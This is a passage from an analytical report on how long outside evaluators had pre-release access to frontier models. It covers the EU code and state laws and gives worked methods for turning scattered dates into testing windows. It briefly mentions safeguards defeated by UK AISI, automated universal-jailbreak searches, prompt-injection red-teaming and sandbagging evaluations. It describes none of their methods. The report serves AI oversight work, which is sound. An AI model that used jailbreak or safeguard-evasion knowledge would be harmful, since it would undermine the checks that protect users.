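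The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary covers the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe" model. An outsider who finds no testing dates for a minor update therefore can't tell whether the developer kept the testing period private or didn't have one.

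The Code does not require signatories to give dates for their tests, though it requires dates elsewhere. After a serious incident, they must report when it started and ended, or their best approximations. When they update a Model Report, they must include a changelog with the date of the change.

The AI Office may still be able to establish a model's testing window long after release, because signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and provide it on request.

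### Other standards and laws

AEF-1, a voluntary standard by Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to miclchen's quotation, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". The EU code has the same number, but AEF-1 ties it to how new the system is, so a small update wouldn't need as long. The quoted sentence is about giving evaluators time, and an evaluator could follow it without publishing how much time it had.

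STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), takes the opposite approach. It covers how developers report their chemical and biological tests and sets no minimum testing time. One of its items is how long the relevant teams had to interpret the results. That figure would help show whether a developer rushed its decision, but it covers only the last stage of testing, so a developer could report it without revealing when an outside evaluator first got the model.

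California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Developers therefore have to disclose when a model was released, but not when evaluators first got access to it. A developer could describe the "extent" of an evaluator's involvement by stating how long it had access, or by only naming the evaluator and what it tested.

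New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it is unlikely to lead developers to disclose many more testing dates. Neither law sets a minimum testing time.

Industry proposals have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose, including "the resources available". In the EU code, "resources" would cover an evaluator's time, but OpenAI is summarising its own playbook, which doesn't call for disclosing how many days an evaluator had access.

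### What evaluators can do in three weeks or in 20 days

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed account of what evaluators can do in different lengths of time. Their taxonomy classifies an outside evaluator's access by how deeply it can examine the model, how much the developer tells it, and how long it has. For time, they compare windows of about one to three weeks with those of 20 business days or more.

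They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts and attacks, run public benchmarks and reuse existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software around the model or rerun failed tests. Their estimates of what the model can do may therefore be too low, and they can't be very confident in them.

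With at least 20 business days, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix problems and repeat runs until the results are statistically reliable. This makes them more likely to find hidden abilities and gives governments and the public more reason to trust the results.

Developers bear most of the burden of a longer window, because they need staff to oversee the evaluation and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much over the 20 days that the evaluator's version is no longer close to the released one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would give developers and evaluators less to negotiate, and that a dedicated contact person at the company would help.

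Three weeks is 15 business days, so a window of 16 to 19 business days falls in neither of their two categories. METR's window for GPT-5, 17 business days from first access to preliminary results, is one example.

They also assume that an evaluator has the same number of staff however long it has the model, so more time means more expert hours. A larger team could make up for some of the days lost in a short window, but not all, because an evaluator has to see a test fail before fixing and rerunning it.

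The taxonomy is a reasonable judgement based on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment in which evaluators tested the same model for different lengths of time. UK AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so the taxonomy is more convincing about what a short test can miss than about what it can find.

### How many evaluators have dates

The table below counts how often dates are missing, with one entry for each pairing of an outside evaluator and a model. An evaluator that tested a model on two subjects, as CAISI did with GPT-5.5, counts once. An entry is "dated" if the developer or the evaluator published at least the day access or testing began, and "duration only" if they published a length without a start date. All other entries are "undated", even if an analyst can work out a latest possible date.

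| Release | Dated | Duration only | Undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | | Apollo |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | CAISI | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | UK AISI, CAISI | |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular, Apollo |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | | | METR, SecureBio |
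| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | | Apollo | Gray Swan, UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | | METR | |
| **Total (21)** | **5** | **5** | **11** |

Just over half of the 21 entries have neither a date nor a length. Only three have enough information to determine when the work started and ended: METR with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.5, and SecureBio with GPT-5.5. The other two dated entries, UK AISI with Sonnet 4.5 and Apollo with Opus 4.6, don't include when access ended.

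These totals come from a sample of releases by two developers. The sample leaves out several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and may leave out some evaluators of the models it includes. The entries for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 rely largely on miclchen, who collected only evaluations with some published timing, so the table omits any evaluators of those two models without published timing.

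This selection may make Anthropic look better than a full count would. Seven of Anthropic's eight entries have a date or a length, compared with three of OpenAI's 13. The selection also makes it hard to tell whether disclosure has got worse. Four of the eight entries up to February 2026 are dated, compared with one of the 13 since then, but only the earlier group depends on miclchen's selection.

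The entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra give a fairer picture, because the table includes every outside organisation whose findings OpenAI reported by name in those models' system cards. Of those ten entries, one has dates, one has only a duration and eight have neither. Counting GPT-5.5's tests by subject would raise its total from five to seven, but still only SecureBio's would have dates.

Google, xAI and Meta are not in the table. miclchen's compilation, which runs to April 2026, lists no xAI or Meta models and no Google models after February 2024. This is only weak evidence that these companies published no testing times, because an AI model did the searching. Until someone has read the system cards, these companies should be marked "not checked" rather than "not disclosed".

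### Kinds of gap

Some developers give a duration that is too vague to use. In its technical report, as quoted by miclchen, Google wrote that external testing groups had a "February 2024" checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro "for a number of weeks". That means at least two weeks, with no upper limit. Google announced the model on 15 February 2024, so if the checkpoint dated from that month, the testers had it for at most 14 days before the announcement, and any further testing happened afterwards. The phrase, however, reads like a description of pre-release testing.

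OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses a similarly imprecise phrase, reporting that Microsoft's AI red team spent "several weeks" on multiple checkpoints, with more than 70 experts. As miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the team isn't an independent evaluator in the usual sense, and an analyst might not want to count it at all.

Developers sometimes publish a model card after the model's release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. An analyst can't assume that all the results in a late card predate the release, because the developer could have run some of the tests afterwards.

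The EU code also allows developers to send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. They must provide an interim version without delay, but it needs to cover only their reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risks. The description of evaluators' access can wait for the full report, so even the AI Office may not know how long testing lasted for up to three weeks after release.

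Other cards leave out the evaluators' names. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI refers to "sustained expert jailbreaking" of its biological safeguards without naming the experts or saying how long they worked. An analyst who knows a tester's name can look for that tester's own report, which is where METR's dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came from, but has nowhere else to look if the tester is anonymous.

A newer model's card can also reveal tests of older models, so it is worth searching even when an analyst is interested only in an older one. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compares Apollo's results for that model with Apollo's results for pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but doesn't say there when Apollo tested either checkpoint.

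Developers usually give no dates for internal testing, though the test data can narrow down when it happened, as with OpenAI's test of Astra on recent vulnerabilities. For one check on GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It must have done this after GPT-5.4 went into public use and before GPT-5.5's release on 23 April 2026.

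### Why developers leave the dates out

No developer whose documents are discussed here has explained why it leaves out testing dates. The closest is a remark in OpenAI's submission to the OECD pilot that the company reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". This gives OpenAI discretion over which findings to include but doesn't address dates.

Commercial secrecy is one possible reason for leaving out these dates, but it can't explain the omissions in the GPT-5.5 card. Rivals could use the date an evaluator received a checkpoint to estimate when the model was nearly ready and how long the company takes to get from there to a launch. By publishing SecureBio's dates, OpenAI had already disclosed that two checkpoints existed by 9 April, and the other four evaluators' dates would have added little.

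Some companies may also leave out testing times to avoid embarrassment, since anyone can compare published dates with the 20-day benchmark. But companies have published durations far below it. SecureBio's dates amount to six working days, and Anthropic included UK AISI's three working days in the Opus 4.6 card.

A more likely explanation is that nobody has the job of recording the dates. A developer may leave it to the evaluator to publish its schedule, while the evaluator may need the developer's permission to do so. The GPT-5.5 card fits this explanation. OpenAI uses almost the same sentence there to introduce CAISI's cyber tests and UK AISI's. It evidently had a standard way of describing which versions an evaluator received, but the description didn't include when the evaluator received them.

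## How do scattered dates become a length with an error range?

Because so many dates are missing, an analyst often knows only a range of possible dates for when testing started and another for when it ended. It is better to record the earliest and latest possible dates for each event and calculate the shortest and longest testing periods they allow, because subtracting one best guess from another hides the uncertainty.

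### The procedure

1. Make a separate line for each evaluator, each subject it tested and each checkpoint it received.
2. Choose the span to measure, and the event that marks each end of it.
3. Write down the earliest and latest possible start and the earliest and latest possible end, with the source or assumption behind each date.
4. Calculate the shortest and longest length.
5. Compare the result with any length the developer or evaluator published.
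6. Count the working days on a calendar, for both the shortest and the longest window.

One evaluation can need several lines, one for each version of the model. Before its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had the early checkpoint for 11 days, a version of that checkpoint with visible reasoning for 10, and the later checkpoint for 8. These periods overlapped, so an analyst shouldn't add them up and record 29 days for an evaluation that lasted 11.

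If testing started between dates s1 and s2 and ended between dates e1 and e2, the shortest possible window runs from the latest start to the earliest end and lasts e1 − s2 days. The longest runs from the earliest start to the latest end and lasts e2 − s1 days. Both are one day longer if testing was still going on during the last day.

Red-teamers had access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. If "early" and "late" mean the first and last ten days of the month, access started between 1 and 10 March and ended between 21 and 30 June. Counting both the first and last days, the shortest possible window, 10 March to 21 June, is 104 days, and the longest, 1 March to 30 June, is 122 days. Both include the weeks after launch.

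The uncertainties in a testing window's start and end dates add up to the uncertainty in its length. Each end of the GPT-4o window could move by nine days, so the length could vary by 18 days. That makes little difference to a window of about sixteen weeks, but the same uncertainty would make METR's seven days with o1-preview impossible to measure.

Lengths near the middle of a range are usually more likely than those at the edges, because an extreme length requires both the start and end dates to be extreme. GPT-4o has ten possible start dates and ten possible end dates. Of the 100 combinations, one gives 104 days, one gives 122, and 70 give between 109 and 117. But this count treats every day as equally likely, and nobody outside OpenAI can know whether that is true. The range also depends on what "early" means. If it stretches to 15 March, the shortest length is 99 days instead of 104.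 The record should therefore give the full range and the assumption behind it, without a best estimate.

The formula also assumes that any possible start could go with any possible end, which isn't true when someone has published the length. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. If an analyst learned that the testing started between 24 and 31 August 2026, it must have finished between 26 August and 2 September, and the formula would give a shortest window of minus four days and a longest of ten. The testing still lasted three days, so the dates only show when those days could fall.

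Without an earliest possible start date, the length of testing has no upper limit. GPT-5.6 Sol has no published access dates, so the entry for its length has to stay blank. In earlier tests of OpenAI's models, METR had 11 days between first access and preliminary results for Codex-Max and 23 for GPT-5, but these figures can't be used to infer how long it had with Sol.

The date most often missing is the one when access ended. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could give evaluators temporary accounts that switch off automatically, a security measure used in other industries. A developer that did this would have a record of the exact end date, even if it didn't publish it.

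### Counting the days

Subtracting the start date from the end date leaves out one of the days on which someone could have worked. The GPT-5.5 card's "from April 2nd to 9th" could mean seven days or eight, and only SecureBio's own "through April 9th" shows that it was eight. When no document makes this clear, the record should allow for an error of one day.

The release date can also be off by a day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November, but OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), which announced that the model was available "today", is dated 19 November. The announcement is better evidence of the release date. Using the card's date would shorten the access-to-release span from 15 calendar days to 14, or from 11 working days to 10.

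The number of calendar days in a testing period given in working days depends on the weekday testing started. UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 took three calendar days if testing started on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and five if it started on a Thursday or Friday. The usual shortcut of multiplying by seven and dividing by five gives 4.2 days, which matches neither. The EU code's 20 business days take up 26 calendar days if they start on a Monday and 28 otherwise.

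Holidays also complicate the count. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, but two of those were Good Friday and Easter Monday. Both are public holidays in England and much of the EU, leaving four business days there, but neither is a federal holiday in the US. Work doesn't always stop on holidays, either. On 11 November, which is Veterans Day in the US, OpenAI told METR which Codex-Max checkpoint to treat as final. The simplest method is to count weekdays and list any holidays beside the figure.

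### Rounded words

Evaluators often give a length as "two weeks" or "three weeks", and an analyst has to decide what range of days those words could cover. Two models that METR tested have both a rounded length and a set of dates, so the rounding can be checked. Measured from first access to preliminary results, METR's "three weeks" with GPT-5 were 23 days (3.3 weeks) and its "two weeks" with Codex-Max were 11 days (1.6 weeks). Both match METR's wording when rounded to the nearest whole week.

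| Wording | Calendar days, if rounded to the nearest week |
|---|---|
| "A single week" | 4 to 10 |
| "Two weeks" | 11 to 17 |
| "Three weeks" | 18 to 24 |

Two cases are a small test, and Codex-Max would match even if the count ended at its release, since those 15 days also round to two weeks. GPT-5 is more informative because counting to its release gives exactly four weeks, which would not match. METR was therefore evidently counting to about the time it delivered its results.

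With this rounding, METR's "three weeks" for o3 could mean anything from 18 to 24 days, so the top of the range in the o3 entry should rise from 21 days to 24. Rounding doesn't explain OpenAI's figure of 15 days unless OpenAI was counting working days, because METR would presumably have called 15 calendar days (2.1 weeks) two weeks.

The ranges in the table suit lengths estimated after the testing. CAISI's "one-week window" with Claude Opus 4.5 sounds more like a period agreed in advance, so it was probably seven days, or five if it ran from Monday to Friday.

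### GPT-5: 17 working days or 20

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 has three dates: first access to a checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025, preliminary results on Friday 1 August, and release on Thursday 7 August. No US federal holidays fell in that period, so every weekday can be counted as a working day.

| Dates (2025) | Weekdays | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 July | 2 | 2 |
| 14 to 18 July | 5 | 7 |
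| 21 to 25 July | 5 | 12 |
| 28 July to 1 August (preliminary results) | 5 | 17 |
| 4 to 6 August (eve of release) | 3 | 20 |

The count to the results is three days short of the EU code's benchmark, and the count to the day before release meets it exactly. An analyst who excluded the day of first access, as many legal time limits do, would get 19 for the second count, one day short. Two people could therefore use the same correct dates and disagree about whether OpenAI gave METR as much time as the code recommends.

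The results date suits this comparison better, because the benchmark is about how long evaluators have to do their work. But METR may have kept testing until its access ended, on a day that miclchen couldn't establish. If access ended between 1 and 6 August, METR had the model for 23 to 28 calendar days, or 17 to 20 working days. It reached the benchmark only if it still had access on the last day before release. Even the 1 August limit is an assumption, since METR could have lost access a day or two before it finished writing up.

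METR's 10 July date is for the "first" checkpoint, which implies that OpenAI supplied at least one more. The sources for these three dates don't give a date for any later checkpoint. METR could therefore have spent anywhere from zero to 28 days on the released version, and the 17 working days cover its work on GPT-5 in general.

The sources deserve only moderate confidence. The release date is firm because Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page in its database of models, also gives 7 August. The dates for first access and preliminary results come from miclchen's compilation, which lists them without quoting METR. The compilation does quote METR's "three weeks", and the dates agree with that phrase, so a large error is unlikely. They could still be off by one day, which is enough to change the answer about the benchmark.

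miclchen's entry for GPT-5 also includes "2 weeks" for a prompt-injection red team, which tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or file can hijack a model. The entry has no quotation, start date or named organisation for those two weeks. An analyst should note the figure as a lead to follow up and leave it out of any calculation.

### GPT-5.5: one dated evaluator out of five

SecureBio's dates for GPT-5.5 need no assumptions, and with the release on 23 April 2026 they give three lengths.

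| Span | Calendar days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Access window, 2 to 9 April | 8 | 6 |
| End of access to release, 9 to 23 April | 14 | 9 full weekdays in between |
| First access to release, 2 to 23 April | 21 | 15 |

The first two calendar figures add up to 22 instead of 21 because both include 9 April. The 14-day figure counts 9 April, the last day of access, plus the 13 full days before the release, 10 to 22 April.

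Unlike with GPT-5, the choice of span doesn't affect the benchmark here. Even if SecureBio had kept its access until the day before the release, it would have had only 15 working days.

The later checkpoint's window is less certain. SecureBio gives one set of access dates for "these checkpoints", which, read literally, means it had both for eight days. But SecureBio could naturally have summarized its access this way even if OpenAI had supplied the later checkpoint partway through, in which case the window is one to eight days.

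A one-day window is unlikely, given how much SecureBio did with the later checkpoint. It asked every question in four knowledge tests at least ten times and ran most parts of a nine-part protein design exercise at least 20 times each. But automated tests can run side by side, so the number of runs doesn't prove a minimum number of days. Neither do the 22 hours that three scientists spent talking to the two checkpoints, since a little over seven hours each could fit into one long working day or be spread over all eight days.

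The four evaluators whose tests are undated, CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular and Apollo, must have finished the tests reported in the card before OpenAI published it, so those tests ended by about 22 April. Their earliest possible start is unknown, so we can't put an upper limit on how long the testing lasted.

OpenAI says it updated the cyber safeguards after UK AISI's successful attack and then supplied AISI with a faulty version, so AISI worked on them in at least two stages. This probably took days rather than hours, but OpenAI doesn't say how quickly it made the updates, so an analyst can't calculate the exact time.

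Apollo compared its main checkpoint with "a previous checkpoint", but the card doesn't specify which model that checkpoint belonged to. If it was an earlier version of GPT-5.5, Apollo also worked on two versions, and may have done so in two stages, as AISI did.

Developers often treat evaluators differently, as Anthropic did with Apollo and UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave SecureBio eight days, but that doesn't show that it gave every evaluator about eight.

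The descriptions of the versions tested also don't establish that CAISI and UK AISI had at most 13 calendar days, or nine working days, for testing. That limit assumes the "representative launch checkpoint" the institutes received didn't exist until SecureBio had finished with its own two, which would place their testing between 10 and 22 April. But OpenAI may have described the same checkpoint in two ways, or sent them a newer one while SecureBio was still working.

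We can't work out how long testing lasted from the tests themselves either. UK AISI had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network ten times, an exercise that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. But the model may have needed much more or less time, and AISI may have run the ten attempts at once.

An analyst can write that GPT-5.5 had at least five outside evaluators, that one of them had eight days, and that nobody has disclosed how long the others had. Eight days is the only length on record, but it would be wrong to write that GPT-5.5 was tested for eight days.

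### Combining several evaluators

Readers usually want one figure per model, and there are three common ways to get one from several evaluators. Suppose Heron, the invented model, had two more evaluators before its limited release on 24 March 2026.

| Evaluator | Access | Calendar days | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 18 March | 17 | 13 |
| B | 9 to 13 March | 5 | 5 |
| C | 12 to 23 March | 12 | 8 |
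| **Longest window** | 2 to 18 March | **17** | **13** |
| **First start to last end** | 2 to 23 March | **22** | **16** |
| **Sum of evaluator-days** | | **34** | **26** |

The longest window is the most time any one evaluator had to develop and repeat its tests. It is the figure to compare with the EU code's benchmark, because that benchmark concerns the time each evaluation needs. The shortest window should go beside it, because the other evaluators may have had far less time, as B did.

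The span from the first start date to the last end date shows how long outsiders were involved before release, but it can include long gaps. If one evaluator had a model from 5 to 11 January and another from 9 to 15 March, the span would be 70 days, although outsiders had the model for only 14 of them.

The sum of evaluator-days is the total time the developer gave outsiders. For Heron it is 26 working days, although no evaluator had more than 13. Three teams working at once can cover three subjects, but none gains extra days to fix a test that failed. The sum also doesn't account for team size.

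The three measures also need different evidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI's testing lasted eight days from 13 November 2025, and CAISI had a week, with no dates given. Assuming CAISI's week was exactly seven days, the longest window is eight days and the sum is 15 whenever that week fell, but the span from first start to last end depends on its dates. If CAISI's week fell inside AISI's eight days, the span is eight days. If it ran from 17 to 23 November, the eve of the release, the span is 11. If it came before AISI started, the span is longer still, with no upper limit.

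The 15-day total combines eight days of active testing by AISI with CAISI's one-week access window. An analyst should label the total as mixed or give the two figures separately.

For GPT-5.5, all three measures are only minimums. The longest window and the span from first start to last end were each at least eight days. The sum was at least 12 evaluator-days, if each of the four undated evaluators had the model for at least one day. The real sum could easily be several times that, so comparing 12 with the total for a model whose evaluators all published their dates would be misleading.

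### A model entry for GPT-5.5

A complete entry should let someone else repeat the calculation and see which parts rest on judgement. It should also give a confidence level for each length. "High" means the organisation that acted gave the dates and no other source contradicts them. "Medium" means the length relies on a secondhand source or an approximate word that fits the other evidence, as with GPT-5. "Low" means it relies on an inference or an ambiguous phrase.

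The entry below uses 23 April 2026, the date on OpenAI's card, as the release date. If SecureBio's planned rerun on the released model took place, it should have its own line and dates, because combining it with the April access would extend an eight-day window past the release.

| Evaluator and subject | Version | Dates (2026) | Length and range | Source | Confidence in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
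| SecureBio, biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, both slightly different from the released model | Access 2 to 9 April, inclusive | 8 calendar days, 6 weekdays (4 without Good Friday and Easter Monday) | SecureBio; OpenAI agrees | High |
| SecureBio, later checkpoint only | The more recent of the two | Start 2 to 9 April, end 9 April | 1 to 8 calendar days | SecureBio | Low |
| CAISI, biology and cyber | Representative launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | Start not disclosed, finished by 22 April | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Not rated |
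| UK AISI, cyber capabilities | Representative launch checkpoint, and one with reduced refusals | Start not disclosed, finished by 22 April | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Not rated |
| UK AISI, cyber safeguards | At least two configurations, the last one faulty | Start not disclosed, finished by 22 April | Not disclosed; more than six hours of expert work | OpenAI | Not rated |
| Irregular, cyber | Described only as GPT-5.5 | Start not disclosed, finished by 22 April | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Not rated |
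| Apollo, sandbagging | Representative checkpoint of the final model | Start not disclosed, finished by 22 April | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Not rated |

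## Do the reconstructed windows show that testing time has shrunk?

Comparing entries like the one for GPT-5.5 lets us check the best-known claim about testing time. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers once had months with a new model but now had days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary from the same day, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. The claim covers both OpenAI's own staff and the groups that assess its models.

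Testers had six months with GPT-4 but days with o3, which was about to be released, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some testers got less than a week. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

They also said that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests of whether its models could be misused, for example to develop biological weapons. These tests require custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning (training the model further for a particular task). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Counting the days spent on testing wouldn't reveal an omission like that.

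According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied by pointing to efficiency gains from automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee had criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of final models, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical. It also said that developers are not required to fine-tune models for testing, and that it follows best practices and documents them. OpenAI argued that the testing time was enough, and The Decoder does not report the company denying that the time had become shorter.

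### The windows on record

The table lists outside evaluations with a published length or enough dates to calculate one. Lengths are in calendar days, with weekdays in brackets where the dates allow a count.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Kind of span | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts, as a group | Start of recruitment to release | 182 to 242 days | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
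| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | Access, possibly after the announcement | "A number of weeks" | Google, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers, as a group | First access to release | 64 to 73 days | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | Access | 13 days (9) | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Access | 7 days (5) | METR, quoted by miclchen |
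| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access | 7 days (5) | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Active testing, possibly after release | About a week | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Active testing | 15 to 24 days (11 to 18) | OpenAI; METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access to preliminary results | 23 days (17) | miclchen |
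| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access to release | 7 days (5) | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | First access to preliminary results | 11 days (9) | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Active testing | 8 days (6) | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | Access | One week | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
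| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Active testing | 3 working days | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | Access | One week | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | First access to release | 12 days (8) | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Access | 8 days (6) | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Active testing | 3 days | OpenAI |
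| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Access | 10 working days | METR |

At first sight, the table supports the Financial Times. The only testing windows that lasted months were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and from September 2024 onwards no evaluator had more than about four weeks.

But o3, the model in the article, is a poor example of the change. METR's work on it lasted at least 15 days and ended by 15 April, so it began at least ten days before the article appeared. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5, two months earlier, fit the article's description much better. The eight sources may have been talking about OpenAI's staff or about evaluators that published nothing.

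Testing time also went up after the report. METR first got access to GPT-5 in July 2025, four weeks before its release, compared with one week for GPT-4.5. miclchen notes that GPT-5's window was apparently the longest documented among recent models. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, twice as long as with GPT-4.5. The table shows a large drop between May and September 2024 and no steady decline since.

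### What the early figures measure

The drop in 2024 coincides with a change in the evidence. Both long windows describe groups of people OpenAI recruited individually, while nearly all the later rows describe a single organisation running its own tests. The GPT-4 figure is also an upper limit, because it starts with recruitment. The Financial Times's six months is about the lower end of the GPT-4 range, so its sources may have been counting from roughly the same point.

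Some evidence suggests that GPT-4's testers did have months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that one person told the Financial Times that tests had uncovered dangerous capabilities two months into the testing phase. If that is right, testing lasted more than 60 days, over twice as long as METR had with GPT-5 between first access and release. But the source is unnamed and was recalling events from two years earlier, and the account doesn't show how long any one evaluator had.

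A long window doesn't prove careful testing, as GPT-4o shows. Its red-teamers first got access nine to ten weeks before launch, the second-longest span in the table. Yet Windows Central also mentions a 2024 report that OpenAI rushed the launch and left its safety team little time. A source in that report said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Both accounts can be true, because outside red-teamers and in-house staff work to separate schedules. The table covers only outside evaluators, so it can't be used to check the part of the Financial Times's claim about OpenAI's staff.

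The rows are easier to compare using only one kind of span, and nine of these evaluations have a span from first access to release. GPT-4o's is 64 to 73 days. The other eight, in order of release, are 15 days (o1-mini), 9 (o1-preview), 7 (GPT-4.5), 28 (GPT-5), 7 (Sonnet 4.5), 15 (Codex-Max), 12 (Apollo with Opus 4.6) and 21 (SecureBio with GPT-5.5). The first four average just under 15 days and the last four just under 14. The evidence for a decline therefore depends on GPT-4o, whose span began when the first of more than 100 people got access.

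The spans also cover different kinds of work, from biology tests to checks for sabotage, and different kinds of model. Codex-Max was a specialised coding model, while GPT-5 was a general one. An evaluator might need less time for some kinds of work or model than for others, so a shorter span doesn't necessarily mean that a developer became less generous with testing time.

The rows are also a selected sample, because just over half of the evaluations in the sample of recent releases had no published length. This could distort the trend in either direction. Evaluators may be more likely to publish a length when they want to complain about it, which would make recent windows look too short. Developers may prefer to publish long ones, which would make recent windows look too long.

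### METR alone

Following one evaluator removes some of these differences. METR is the only candidate, with eight of the 19 rows, while no other evaluator has more than three. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Three cover Chinese models that it tested without the developer's involvement, and the other 12 came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic.

Seven of those 12 have a recorded length. Excluding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR may have tested after its release, leaves six data points.

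| Release | METR's working days |
|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 (5 with o1-preview) |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 11 to 18 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 |

The six data points form 15 pairs of an earlier and a later release. If we take nine days for the o1 models, METR had more time with the later model in eight pairs, less in five and the same in one. The remaining pair, o3 and GPT-5, can't be ranked because the range for o3 is too wide. Comparing only two releases could support either answer, because METR's time doubled between GPT-4.5 and Opus 5.5 but fell by about 40% between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5.

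Even these six don't all measure the same thing. The figure for o3 is a length of work, those for GPT-5 and Codex-Max run from first access to preliminary results, and those for GPT-4.5 and Opus 5.5 are lengths of access. Only three releases (the o1 pair, GPT-5 and Codex-Max) have a dated first access and a dated end of work, and their lengths go up and then down again.

METR's series therefore gives no sign that its testing time has shrunk since September 2024, but it starts too late to test the claim about GPT-4. METR, then called ARC Evals, did evaluate GPT-4 and published its report in March 2023. The length of that testing window would be the best single check on the Financial Times's comparison, but miclchen's compilation doesn't give it. The compilation also has no length for GPT-4o. METR published its GPT-4o report on 7 August 2024, 86 days after launch, so some or all of the work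 may have come after the release.

The series also has few recent points. The claim was about OpenAI, whose last METR window of known length is from November 2025, because METR gave no length for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos 5 and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also mention METR tests, which METR's own list omits. Those cards are the obvious place to look for more points.

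### Explanations other than less care

If testers did get less time after GPT-4, the reason could be commercial pressure, as the Financial Times's sources said, or that developers needed less time to do the same amount of checking.

Tests take a long time to build and much less time to run again. When OpenAI recruited its first outside experts for GPT-4, it asked them to "qualitatively probe" the model, which is slow, exploratory work. By June 2026 it had a large stock of tests to reuse. For its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it ran a medical benchmark more than a year old and image tests that it had introduced with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

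Automation can also fit more testing into the same number of days. In that card, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick. A thousand A100s would need about 29 days to do that much computing, and ten thousand would need about three. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI did a lot of testing, but the time it took depends on how many chips ran at once, so we can infer almost nothing about its length.

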